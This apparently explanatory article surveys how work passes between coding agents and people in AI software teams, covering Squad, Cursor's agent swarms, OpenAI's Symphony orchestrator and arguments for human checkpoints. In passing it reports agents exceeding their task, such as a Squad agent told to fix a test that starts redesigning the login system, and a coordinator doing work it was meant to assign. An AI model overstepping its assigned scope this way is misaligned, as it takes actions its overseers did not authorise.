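# Human routing in AI software teams: what handoffs cost and which coordination steps can be automated

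## How work passes between agents and people in an AI software team

An AI software team is a group of agents that write software together, usually with at least one person in charge. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal and a file editor, to carry out a task in many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook account, in which an agent has two parts: the model, and a "harness" of ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, calls the tools and returns the results to the model. Each agent in a team has a role, which in practice means a written instruction and a set of tools. A planner turns a request into a list of changes, a coder makes them, a tester checks that the result works, and a reviewer reads the code for faults. The same model can fill all four roles.

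The team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store with a record of every change. Agents and developers normally work on separate copies, then submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to check. Small programs called tests do part of the checking by running the new code and comparing the result with the expected one. If the changes pass, someone merges the pull request, which adds it to the shared code, and a later release makes that code available to users. The volume of changes can be large. OpenAI started an empty repository in August 2025 and built it up with Codex, its coding agent. Five months later, it held about a million lines of code, after roughly 1,500 pull requests.

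A handoff is any transfer of work, finished or not, from one agent or person to another. In human routing, a person decides which agent gets the work next and passes along the instructions, files or results. Many teams still work this way.

### One ticket, eight steps

Suppose a team receives this ticket (a short written request for a change): "Add a CSV export to the billing page." The team needs to add a button that lets customers download their invoices as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. This is a very small change, but besides the work itself, it needs eight coordination steps to move the work along or release it.

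The first step is *assigning*, which means deciding which agent takes which ticket, and when. A person can do this, or an orchestrator (software, or a lead agent, that assigns work to other agents and tracks its state), or the agents can take tickets from a list themselves. Assigning tends to go wrong when whoever decides doesn't know what else is in progress. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a developer has one ticket for a CSV export and another for splitting a long list into pages. Planning software detects that both change the same file and proposes doing them one after the other. Without that check, two agents may overwrite each other's work. One developer interviewed for the paper had found that reconciling such overlaps took longer than doing the tickets in sequence.

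The next step is *carrying context*. Besides the eight-word ticket, the planner needs to know where the billing code is, what conventions the project follows, and any relevant earlier decisions, such as showing every amount in the customer's own currency. A person can paste this in, a lead agent can write it into the instructions, or the planner can read it in project files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a lead agent can start several "teammates". According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but none of the lead's earlier conversation. If the currency rule came up only in that conversation and the lead leaves it out of the prompt, the coder will export everything in dollars and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

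While reading the code, the planner finds that the ticket doesn't say whether the file should include refunded invoices. *Answering questions* means getting a question like this to whoever can answer it and getting the answer back. Normally that is the person who wrote the ticket, but sometimes a lead agent can find the answer in the project's documents. The agent may guess instead of asking, or it may ask and get no reply. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed, most of whom ran three sessions at once, periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question. One remedy, in Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), is for agents to save up their questions and ask a person all of them at once.

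The planner now tries to query the billing database to see what an invoice record looks like. *Permitting actions* often involves a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. The prompt shows the exact command, and the answer is yes or no. A person can answer it directly or set rules in advance that do so, but other agents generally cannot answer it. In a Claude Code team, all teammates' prompts appear in the lead's session for the human user, and a message from another agent does not count as that user's consent. Work stalls if nobody answers, but a person who approves a command carelessly may let an agent delete live invoices.

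*Approving plans* happens before any code exists. The planner proposes a button, a function that turns invoices into rows, and a few tests, and a person or a lead agent accepts the proposal or sends it back. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the lead agent rejected a plan because it lacked a database migration, the change to the database's structure that the new feature would need. Fixing that in a plan takes much less work than fixing it in finished code. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code approves a teammate's plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Even an attentive reader will miss some things at this stage. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work with agents, and one of them explained that a plan cannot hold everything the developer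 intends. The agent guesses at the rest, and the developer discovers the guesses only when checking the result.

The coder now writes the export and the tester runs it. Suppose a test fails because a comma in a customer's company name pushes the rest of the row one column over. Somebody has to assign the repair and take the failing case back to the coder, so the ticket repeats some of its earlier steps. People are also involved at several stages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers begin to oversee agents as early as configuration and planning, and continue through verification.

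*Reviewing code* starts when the coder submits the pull request. The reviewer gets the changed lines, a description and the test results, and either approves the change or returns a list of faults. The reviewer can be an agent, a person, or one followed by the other. In 102 Reddit threads that Park and colleagues also analysed, review was the part of supervision that developers delegated to agents most, often to a model from a different company than the coder's. The danger is that a faulty change can look correct. Suppose the export contains every customer's invoices instead of only the signed-in customer's. The tests pass because they used a single customer, and a reviewer who sees the code but doesn't know what it is for may approve it.

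*Merging* requires only an approval, the test results, and the current state of the shared code. A person can do it, or software can do it automatically once the checks pass. Two pull requests that work separately can break when combined, so the test results may no longer hold if the shared code has changed since the tests ran. This risk grows the longer a pull request waits.

A person, an automatic pipeline or an agent handles *releasing* (one engineering team at Anthropic added a release-manager agent). The job requires knowing which changes are going out and how to withdraw them. Releasing too hastily would show customers each other's invoices, and releasing late keeps them from using a button that is already finished.

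### Four channels

The oldest channel is a person copying text between tools. In *I built agmsg so Claude Code and Codex could stop using me*, the developer fujibee describes pasting Claude Code's output into Codex for review and then taking the feedback back to Claude Code, dozens of times a day, and occasionally pasting the wrong thing. Copying needs no setup and works between any two programs, so presumably that is why it persists. The person can also notice when something looks wrong.

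When agents message each other directly, no person has to pass the messages along. In a Claude Code team, each agent has a mailbox, and the software delivers messages to it automatically. Some developers build their own version. One developer in the threads that Park and colleagues read had a relay between Claude and Codex that stopped and alerted its owner whenever anything odd happened. Messages are quick, but each one reaches only one recipient, and an agent that joins later doesn't see the earlier ones.

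Shared files and version history work better for agents and people who join later. An agent writes what it did or decided in a file in the repository, where the next agent reads it. One such file is a handoff note, which summarizes the goal, work done, evidence and open questions for whoever continues. Git, the version-control program that most teams use, records who changed what and when, so a person can trace a decision afterwards.

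A task tracker holds the list of tickets and the state of each. In Claude Code's version, a task is pending, in progress or completed. No agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a lock stops two agents from claiming the same one. Trackers are good at showing the state of the work but poor at conveying the reasons behind it. The state can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. Trackers also let a person assign work to an agent without opening a session with it. Osmani describes how a developer can assign a GitHub ticket to the Copilot agent and get back a draft pull request. Symphony, an orchestrator from OpenAI, starts agents from the tickets on a board.

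### Squad, a team that works through files

Squad is an open-source project for running a team of agents inside a repository. GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* (2026) describes the standard team as a lead, a frontend developer (for what users see), a backend developer (for the data and logic behind it) and a tester. A coordinator agent takes the user's request and passes it to the right specialist. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* states the design principle that an agent should be easy to start and safe to throw away, because everything worth remembering is stored in Git.

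For the billing ticket, the coordinator would consult routing.md, a file that lists which agent handles each kind of work, and start the backend developer. That agent reads its charter (what it handles and what it must leave to others), its own history on the project, and decisions.md, the team's shared list of decisions. The currency rule would be in that list, with the reason for it. The agent does the work, adds what it learned to its history, and exits, and the next agent uses the files to continue.

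Early on, several agents wrote to the same shared file at nearly the same time. Each addition made sense on its own, but the combined result was incoherent, and Git did not always detect a conflict. Now each agent saves its decision as a separate file in an inbox, and a component called Scribe merges these files into the shared list.

An agent may ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions, so Squad also enforces some rules in code that runs before an agent acts and can block the action. When the tester rejects a file, Squad can bar the original author from editing it, so another agent or a person has to fix it. Squad can also refuse destructive commands and limit how many questions agents ask the user. Microsoft's sample configuration sets that limit at three per session. Only people merge pull requests, and they review each one first.

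Squad still fails in several ways. An agent told to fix a test may start redesigning the login system. When Squad condenses old memory to save space, the summary can lose the reason for a decision, and the next agent then makes a choice that looks sensible but rests on incomplete information. After its instructions grew past 2,000 lines, the coordinator sometimes did the work itself instead of assigning it. These reports come from Squad's own builders, who don't compare it with other arrangements. The reports are good evidence of how handoffs through files fail, but little evidence of how often.

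### Where the roles came from

Giving agents the roles of a software company became popular in 2023. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had agents work in a fixed order as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Each handed on a document in a set format, from requirements through system design to code and tests. Hong and colleagues preferred documents to free conversation because a message can change a little at every retelling, as in the telephone game.

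*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead let agents talk to each other. In each stage of design, coding and testing, one agent gave instructions and another responded until they agreed. Only the agreed solution went on to the next stage, without the conversation behind it, so the next pair had less text to process but didn't see the reasons. In a test by Qian and colleagues, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's, though both figures depend on the models available at the time.

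These systems built small programs from scratch (ChatDev's example is a board game), and no person stepped in between the request and the result. Agents now work for days or weeks on large existing products, often under a developer who supervises several at once. Orchestrators that assign work as it comes up have mostly replaced the fixed order. Researchers use the original MetaGPT as a baseline to improve on, as in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026).

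Agents without a hierarchy have worked badly together, at least at Cursor, which makes coding software. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first gave all agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one could write at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then split them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them, and added a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. It also tried an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it held up more work than it helped. The remaining roles separate coordinating work from doing it, and no longer copy a company's job titles.

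### Delay and error

Handoffs can cause delay and error. Delay is time an agent or a person spends waiting for the next step. Error covers information lost in a transfer and faults that get past a step meant to catch them. Cursor's locked file and Squad's garbled one each show one of these problems almost in isolation. Cursor's agents spent most of their time waiting, while in Squad nobody had to wait, but the agents destroyed information.

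A team can often reduce delays by accepting more errors, or reduce errors by accepting more delays. If the planner stops to ask about refunded invoices, the ticket waits; if it guesses, the file may be wrong. A slower review might catch the export that leaks other customers' invoices. But errors can also cause delays, and delays can cause errors. A lost instruction causes rework that takes up time later, and a pull request that waits too long may no longer fit the shared code. A team therefore can't tell whether automating a step helped by counting only the hours it saved.

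There are three main views on how to deal with the problems handoffs cause. The first is that agents should route their own work, because people who carry messages and hand out tickets mostly add delays. The second is that people should stay at chosen checkpoints, because some mistakes are too serious to leave to agents. The third is that teams should have fewer handoffs, because any transfer can delay work or lose part of it, whether a person or an agent handles it.

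## The case for letting agents route their own work

People who favor letting agents route their own work point to the limits on engineers' time. A company can pay to run more copies of a coding agent, but it can't add hours to its engineers' day. In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* (2026), OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo argues that the only fundamentally scarce thing on his team is people's attention. If he is right, engineers should choose the goals, describe what a good result looks like, and judge the results, while software decides which agent goes next and watches for stalled sessions.

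Advocates still value human judgment, but they want each judgment to help with more than one task. A person who carries a correction from one agent to another has helped with only one. Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network call with no timeout. The engineer asks Codex to add one, and also to write into the team's reliability rules that every network call needs a timeout. Later agents read the rule before they write code, so nobody has to repeat the correction.

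### Five months without hand-written code

OpenAI tried the idea for five months on a million-line project, which Lopopolo describes in *Harness engineering* (February 2026). No person was allowed to write any of the code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex instead, and they averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, a desktop application. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built a version by hand to compare.

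Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. The agents could write code, but they couldn't see whether the application worked or find out what the team had decided. So the engineers made it possible for each agent to start its own copy of the application, click through it, read its logs, and record a video of a fault before and after the repair. They also moved decisions from chat threads, which the agents couldn't see, into documents in the repository. The team first tried putting all its guidance in one long file, but that left the agents less room for the task itself. A file of about 100 lines now points them to the right document.

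Some context reaches the agents through error messages. Custom checks reject code that breaks the project's rules, and each message explains how to fix the problem. The agent gets the rule when it needs it, without a person having to notice the mistake and explain the rule.

Agents also handle most of the back-and-forth between coding and review. A coding agent checks its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until all the reviewers are satisfied. Early on, some reviews never ended because the coding agent gave in to every comment. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and let the coding agent postpone or reject comments. Human review of pull requests is optional, few checks can block a merge, and agents often merge their own work. Most human review now happens after the merge, when Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to see where agents are struggling.

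The "0% human review" in Latent Space's advertisement for the interview applies only to merging. A person still decides when to prepare a release and must approve a short trial of the application before it goes out to users.

### How Symphony moves a ticket

Better agents made the engineers' days more tiring. In early 2026 a new model raised the team's output from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between five and ten, but switching between sessions left Lopopolo exhausted at the end of each day. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report the same problem more generally at OpenAI in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*. Most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions at once. With more, they became less productive because they forgot which session was doing what and jumped between terminals to get agents back on track. They write that OpenAI had in effect built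 a team of very capable junior engineers and then assigned its human engineers to micromanage them.

Their remedy was Symphony, an orchestrator that OpenAI had already released some weeks before they described it in April 2026. It consists mainly of a written specification, which a coding agent can turn into a working program. Symphony takes its work from Linear, a commercial task tracker. The billing ticket would pass through it like this:

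1. Every 30 seconds, Symphony reads the tracker and sorts the open tickets by priority, then by age. It starts agents on them until it reaches a limit, which is ten at once unless the team changes it.
2. Symphony checks the ticket's "blocked by" links. If another ticket is to redesign the billing page, and someone has marked the export as blocked by it, the export waits until the redesign ticket closes.
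3. Once nothing blocks the ticket, Symphony creates a workspace, a folder for that ticket alone, and starts a Codex agent inside it. The agent's prompt combines the ticket with WORKFLOW.md, a file of standing instructions for how the team handles tickets.
4. The agent works in turns. After each one, Symphony looks at the ticket again and tells the agent to continue if the ticket is still active. If the agent crashes, or shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony ends that attempt and starts another in the same workspace.
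5. When the pull request is ready, the agent can move the ticket to a state such as "Human Review", if the team has set one up. Symphony then stops the agent but keeps the workspace.
6. A person accepts or rejects the result. If the person accepts it, the ticket moves to "Merging", and an agent resolves any conflicts with newer code and sees the change through. In Lopopolo's team, a rejected ticket goes to "Rework", where Symphony deletes the workspace and the pull request, and a new attempt starts from nothing.

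The wait before a retry doubles after each failure, up to five minutes. Before retry n it is min(10 × 2^(n−1), 300) seconds, so the first five waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and every later one is 300. This keeps the delay short after a brief network fault and avoids constant retries during a long one.

For large jobs, an agent first studies the code and proposes a plan. Once people approve it, the agent divides the work into tickets and links those that depend on each other. At OpenAI, agents upgraded one part of an application's software only after other agents had finished a migration that the upgrade depended on. Lopopolo warned in a talk on OpenAI's methods that approving an unread plan can commit an agent to bad instructions. He advised either reviewing the plan carefully or skipping it and writing a better ticket.

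Symphony helps less when an agent has a question. The specification lets each team decide how to handle questions and permission prompts, as long as neither can leave an agent waiting forever. In its example for trusted settings, the software approves every command and file change automatically, and a question to the user counts as a failed run. The next attempt starts from the same ticket, so unless someone has noticed the failure and edited the ticket, the agent will probably have to guess whether the export should include refunded invoices. Guessing avoids the delay but leads to more errors.

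### Merging first and repairing later

Lopopolo defends the project's loose merging rules with the phrase "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The argument can be written as an inequality. Let W be the loss from holding a change for review, which includes the reviewer's time and the risk that the change no longer fits the shared code by the time it merges. Let p be the chance that review would catch a fault, and C the extra loss from repairing that fault after the merge instead of before. Merging without waiting for review makes sense when p × C is less than W.

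As an invented example, if reviewers find a fault in one change out of ten, and a late repair takes an agent 30 extra minutes, then merging first adds an average of three minutes of agent time per change. Waiting until a colleague is free the next morning takes much longer. But the comparison depends heavily on C. An agent can repair a shifted column in an export within minutes, but if the export gives customers each other's invoices, no later pull request can take them back, and one such case could outweigh the time saved on thousands of ordinary changes.

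So the argument holds only under three conditions. There must be enough agents to make repairs quickly, and OpenAI acknowledges that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output. Someone or something must also notice the fault, which is why the engineers put so much work into tests and logs that agents can use. And the fault must do little harm in the meantime. Most users of OpenAI's project were colleagues, and a merge changed nothing on their computers until somebody released a new version. On a website that updates itself at every merge, a fault would reach users immediately.

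Faults must also be repaired before they spread, and the project did less well at this. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their working week, cleaning up its code, which used up the time the policy was meant to save. Repairs became quick only after the team built a second system. They wrote their preferences down as fixed rules and set agents to search for violations in the background. These agents open small repair requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

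Experience also led Cursor to a policy of tolerating some errors when agents merge code and checking strictly before release. Its agents built a web browser in a week-long run that needed no intervention once it had started. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour (a commit is a single saved change in Git). Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every commit to be fully correct brought the work to a standstill. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix a single typo and get in each other's way. When Cursor allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin still thinks such a system needs a separate, clean copy of the code, which an agent checks and repairs before each release.

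### Other teams with nobody in the middle

The browser run depended on an arrangement that Cursor reached after several failures. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can pass parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers carry out single tasks and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff note covering what it did, any concerns and any departures from the instructions. The system delivers the note to the planner that set the task, so no person has to pass information about problems up the hierarchy. The browser was a demonstration that Cursor never meant for outside users, and Fortune (2026) described such systems as buggy, incomplete, expensive and not ready for production.

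Cursor's next attempt, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), went much better. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and never saw the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade them. Lin ran an older and a newer version of the system with the same models and the same time limit. After four hours, the newer version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the older version passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the newer version eventually passed all the tests.

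Most of the improvements Lin describes concern coordination:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, so that two groups of agents don't settle the same question differently.
- When two workers' changes conflict, a third agent with no stake in either one resolves the conflict. Workers had tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own.
- Workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up.

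A lead engineer might do any of these jobs in a human team, but no person could have kept up with the newer system, which peaked at around 1,000 commits per second.

Anthropic has run a large team of agents with even less structure. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux. According to a news report, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, there was no orchestrator. Each agent picked whichever problem seemed most obvious and claimed it by writing a lock file.

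This seems to contradict Cursor's experience with twenty equal agents, which spent most of their time waiting for a lock. The results probably differed because Cursor's agents all needed the same file to coordinate, whereas Carlini's claimed separate tasks. Lin reported that Cursor's agents also avoided hard problems because none of them was responsible for the whole project. Carlini's agents had trouble too when they started on Linux. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, all 16 ran into the same bug, and their fixes overlapped and conflicted. Adding agents didn't help, and work progressed again only after a change in the setup gave each agent its own group of files. The finished compiler produced slower programs than GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off.

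These runs are good evidence that software can route work among many agents for hours or days. But in each of them, most of what the agents needed to know about the goal was already written down. The SQLite manual describes what a database should return, and a compiler can be tested by whether it builds Linux. The billing ticket, by contrast, leaves out whether to include refunds. When Cursor gave its browser agents a vaguer goal, telling them only to implement the web's technical specifications, they spent their effort on features that hardly anyone uses. Lin concludes that the scarce thing in such projects is the right description of what people want. That fits the view that people should concentrate on goals, but it also means that writing a goal down can take much of the attention saved on routing.

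### Six times as many pull requests

The best-known result for this view comes from Symphony. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. That is a sixfold increase, so a team that had merged 10 a week would now merge 60. OpenAI's Filipino translation, *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, gives the figure as "6X", and The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* also has "sixfold". Lopopolo's "five x" in the interview was a loose estimate of productivity.

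The number of merged pull requests shows how fast work gets through the system, and it is a better measure than the number of commits because a commit may never reach anyone. It doesn't measure how large or useful each change was, how many changes needed repair later, or how much of people's time the changes took. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe pull requests as a means to an end.

The number of pull requests may also rise faster than the value of the work. Under Symphony, agents file tickets for improvements they notice while working, and other agents pick up many of those tickets. Engineers start speculative tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before. In a repository like Lopopolo's, every small clean-up by a background agent adds another pull request. Some of this work is surely useful, but a team could double its count by splitting each change in two.

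Cursor's SQLite experiment shows that measures of activity can mislead, since counting commits or lines of code would have favored the worse system. Lin found that with one model, the older system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the newer system's pace. Most of those commits were wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts and created three separate packages for the same part of the database, and Cursor had to stop the run. The newer system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. With another set of models, both systems eventually passed every test, but the older one needed 64,305 lines of code and the newer one 9,908.

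OpenAI's case may have been less extreme, since changes there had to pass tests and often a review. But the sixfold figure covers only "some teams" over three weeks, with no comparison group. Models were also improving at the time, and Lopopolo's team had already gone from 3.5 to between five and ten pull requests per engineer per day before it had Symphony. The share of merged changes that later needed repair and the hours of human attention per finished feature would better measure the value of automatic routing, but OpenAI has published neither for Symphony.

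### What came back to people

Kotliarskyi and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that when they stopped supervising sessions, they could no longer nudge an agent in the middle of a task, and the result sometimes missed the point completely. They treated these failures as a sign that the agents lacked some tool or instruction, and added it for the next attempt. This works well for mistakes that are likely to recur. For a one-off task, a remark at the right moment might have taken less work than a failed attempt and a new rule.

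Some work, mainly tasks that were ambiguous or needed strong judgment, went back to interactive sessions between an engineer and an agent. Lopopolo's two examples in the interview are turning the design for an entirely new product into something people can try, and doing the hardest reorganizations of existing code. In both, he often discovers what the agent needed to know only while watching it work, so he couldn't have put it in the ticket. Kotliarskyi and colleagues see this as a good division of labor, since Symphony handles the routine work and each engineer can concentrate on one hard problem.

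The engineers also had to tell each other what the agents had done. Lopopolo's team holds a 45-minute meeting for this every day, which takes more than five working hours across seven people. Even so, he admits he often lost track of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the tool that agents used to operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't know. With less human routing, people no longer learn about the work by handling it, so they need another way to keep up.

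It is unclear how far the results would carry over to other companies. The OpenAI team started from nothing and could reorganize everything to suit its agents, even replacing its build system several times in a week. Its engineers also have no internal limit on how much they use the models. Lopopolo recommends using over a billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000. In OpenAI's account, Lopopolo cautions that others shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in their repositories, and that nobody yet knows whether code written entirely by agents will keep a coherent design over several years. OpenAI's *Symphony*, the project page, recommends the orchestrator for repositories already prepared in this way and describes it as a preview for testing in trusted environments.

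## The case for keeping people at chosen checkpoints

Lopopolo's team needed a daily meeting to find out what its agents had done, because the engineers no longer learned this by handling the work. People who favor checkpoints want to avoid this. They argue that some handoffs are worth the delay because they make a person look at the work, which no one has to do if every handoff is automated.

Few people who favor human checkpoints would defend pasting text from one tool into another. The newsletter post *Humans Aren't the Bottleneck* separates coordination into mechanical work, judgment and accountability. According to the post, software should do all the mechanical work, which includes passing information between agents, tracking each task's state and noticing when two agents change the same thing. Judgment means deciding what to do about a conflict once the software has found it. Accountability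 means choosing the product's direction and answering for the outcome. The post argues that people who call humans a bottleneck are mostly frustrated by the mechanical work and wrongly conclude that software can take over the rest too.

A team might have its agents stop for a person at four points: after an agent has explored the problem, before a major design decision, when one agent hands over to another, and before a release. The agents would do everything in between on their own. The billing export is too small to need all four stops, but a rewrite of the whole billing system could justify them. There are four arguments for stopping, and they don't all support the same stops.

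### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Suppose the company's biggest customer loads its invoices into accounting software that rejects negative amounts. The account manager knows this, and so does one developer who has dealt with the problem before, but it isn't written down in any file. The coder exports refunds as negative amounts, every test passes, and the customer's next import fails. Either of them could have spotted the problem within seconds of reading the plan.

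Agents also miss things that experienced developers consider too obvious to mention. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave the example of a request for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write the three places into the code, when the program needs a setting for the length of the break. Requirements for security, speed and ease of maintenance often go unstated too.

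A team can write this knowledge down, as OpenAI's engineers did and supporters of automatic routing would recommend, but only if somebody thinks to record it. The interviewed developers couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent would need, and people often remember a fact only when they see a plan that ignores it. So this argument for checkpoints mainly supports showing someone the plan or an early result. The team can then record the answer for later agents, so the same question shouldn't need a person again. The argument also assumes that the person checking has the relevant knowledge. A developer who has never heard of the customer's accounting software would delay the export without improving it.

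### Someone has to answer for the result

Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it. Agents have reversed this, and when changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows. If 30 pull requests arrive each day and people review 20, 200 are waiting after 20 working days, and the oldest may no longer fit the shared code. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote.

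Teams could respond by automating review as well. Ronacher, an open-source developer, compares this to the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then put pressure on the supply of fiber. He doubts that it would remove the need for a person. If agents both write and review the code, whatever reaches a person has already passed the most critical review a machine can give. But machines still can't carry responsibility, so a person has to understand the result well enough to answer for it. Ronacher concludes that he was "the bottleneck all along", even before agents, and will remain so for as long as he is accountable.

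One response is to slow the work down. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. Responsibility could also move upwards, as it did in the textile industry, where bad cloth became the factory's problem instead of the weaver's. Ronacher doesn't know how this would work for software, but he expects people to find some way of taking responsibility because society will demand it. So despite his title, he doesn't think this bottleneck is the final one.

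His argument gives a good reason for someone to be answerable, which the law also requires for some systems, but it doesn't show that this person must read every change. One of the interviewed developers wanted people to take full responsibility for the test cases and treat the code as a black box, which agents could regenerate whenever the requirements changed. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Both accept responsibility but would put the checkpoint in different places. With the black-box approach, the team would catch an export that leaks other customers' invoices only if someone had thought to test it with two customers.

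### Stopping before more work depends on a mistake

Agents can each do good work based on incompatible assumptions. *Humans Aren’t the Bottleneck* calls this "silent divergence". One agent might store invoice amounts in cents while another reads them as dollars. Each part passes its own tests, and nobody notices the mismatch until the team combines the parts. By then, other work may depend on both.

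The case for merging first depended on late repairs being easy. A false assumption in a plan takes more work to repair with every task that agents build on it. In an invented example, one plan in five contains a false assumption that a person would notice. If ten tasks depend on the plan and each takes an agent 30 minutes to redo, skipping a human check wastes an average of 60 minutes of agent time. A 15-minute check might then be worthwhile, although an engineer's time costs more than an agent's and the agents may have to wait for the engineer. If only one task depends on the plan, the average loss is six minutes, and the check probably isn't worthwhile.

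A change of agent is a convenient moment for such a check. A long session eventually fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Many coding agents then automatically summarize the conversation and continue. This is easy, but the developer can't readily see which assumptions the summary kept or which facts it lost. In an explicit handoff, the agent instead leaves a note in the repository, which can also list undocumented pitfalls it found. The developer reads the note, corrects it if necessary, and starts a new agent with it. If the note lists refunds as negative amounts, someone can object before another agent builds a monthly report on the same rule.

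Software can prevent some of these mistakes without a person, as Cursor's shared design documents do. But such documents don't help when every agent makes the same wrong assumption. The team then needs a check by someone or something with information the agents don't have.

### Losing the ability to step in

The oldest argument for keeping people involved comes from factories. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who supervise an automated plant and must take over when it fails. Failures call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal running requires. But skills fade without practice, and people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. An operator who only watches also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel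 for the process.

Asking operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge warns that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people so little practice.

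Software teams usually have more time than the crew of a failing plant. They can withdraw a release and study the code afterwards. But many of today's supervisors also learned by doing the work themselves, and there is some evidence that people understand generated code less well.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had produced in different ways. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted small errors in all three programs, such as a plus swapped for a minus, and asked participants to find them. The assistant had saved participants time in producing the code, but on average they finished the error search 20% faster in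 code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Understanding suffered most among people who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task.

These were small programs, and participants had to understand them soon after producing them, so the experiment can't show what happens to a large system over months. A chat assistant also leaves more of the work to the developer than an agent does. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot. But a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI, except that people who let the AI direct the work struggled when they later had to work without it.

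Practitioners call the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand "cognitive debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources about it. In these accounts, the debt builds up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and becomes apparent when someone has to change or explain the code. The review doesn't measure how common this is. It also points out that developers have always used code they didn't fully understand, and that one person's ignorance does little harm if a colleague has the missing knowledge.

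A team that uses agents may have nobody who understands the code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a practitioner said of bugs that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then relies on its tests to confirm the repair. This may work for most bugs, but the team has nobody ready to step in when the agent fails.

Checkpoints could help by giving people regular practice. The practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest changes small enough to review, written reasons for design decisions, and "comprehension gates", where developers must understand a change before it can proceed. An approval button alone wouldn't give them that practice, just as copying numbers into a log didn't give it to Bainbridge's operators.

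### Comments that wait for the end of a phase

A checkpoint doesn't have to bring the agents to a halt. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TheBotCompany*, built an orchestrator that reads people's comments only at certain moments. It divides a project into milestones, each with three phases:

1. In the Strategy phase, a manager agent reads the project's goal and its list of open issues, then sets the next milestone and a budget of work cycles.
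2. In the Execution phase, another manager creates worker agents for the milestone and assigns their tasks.
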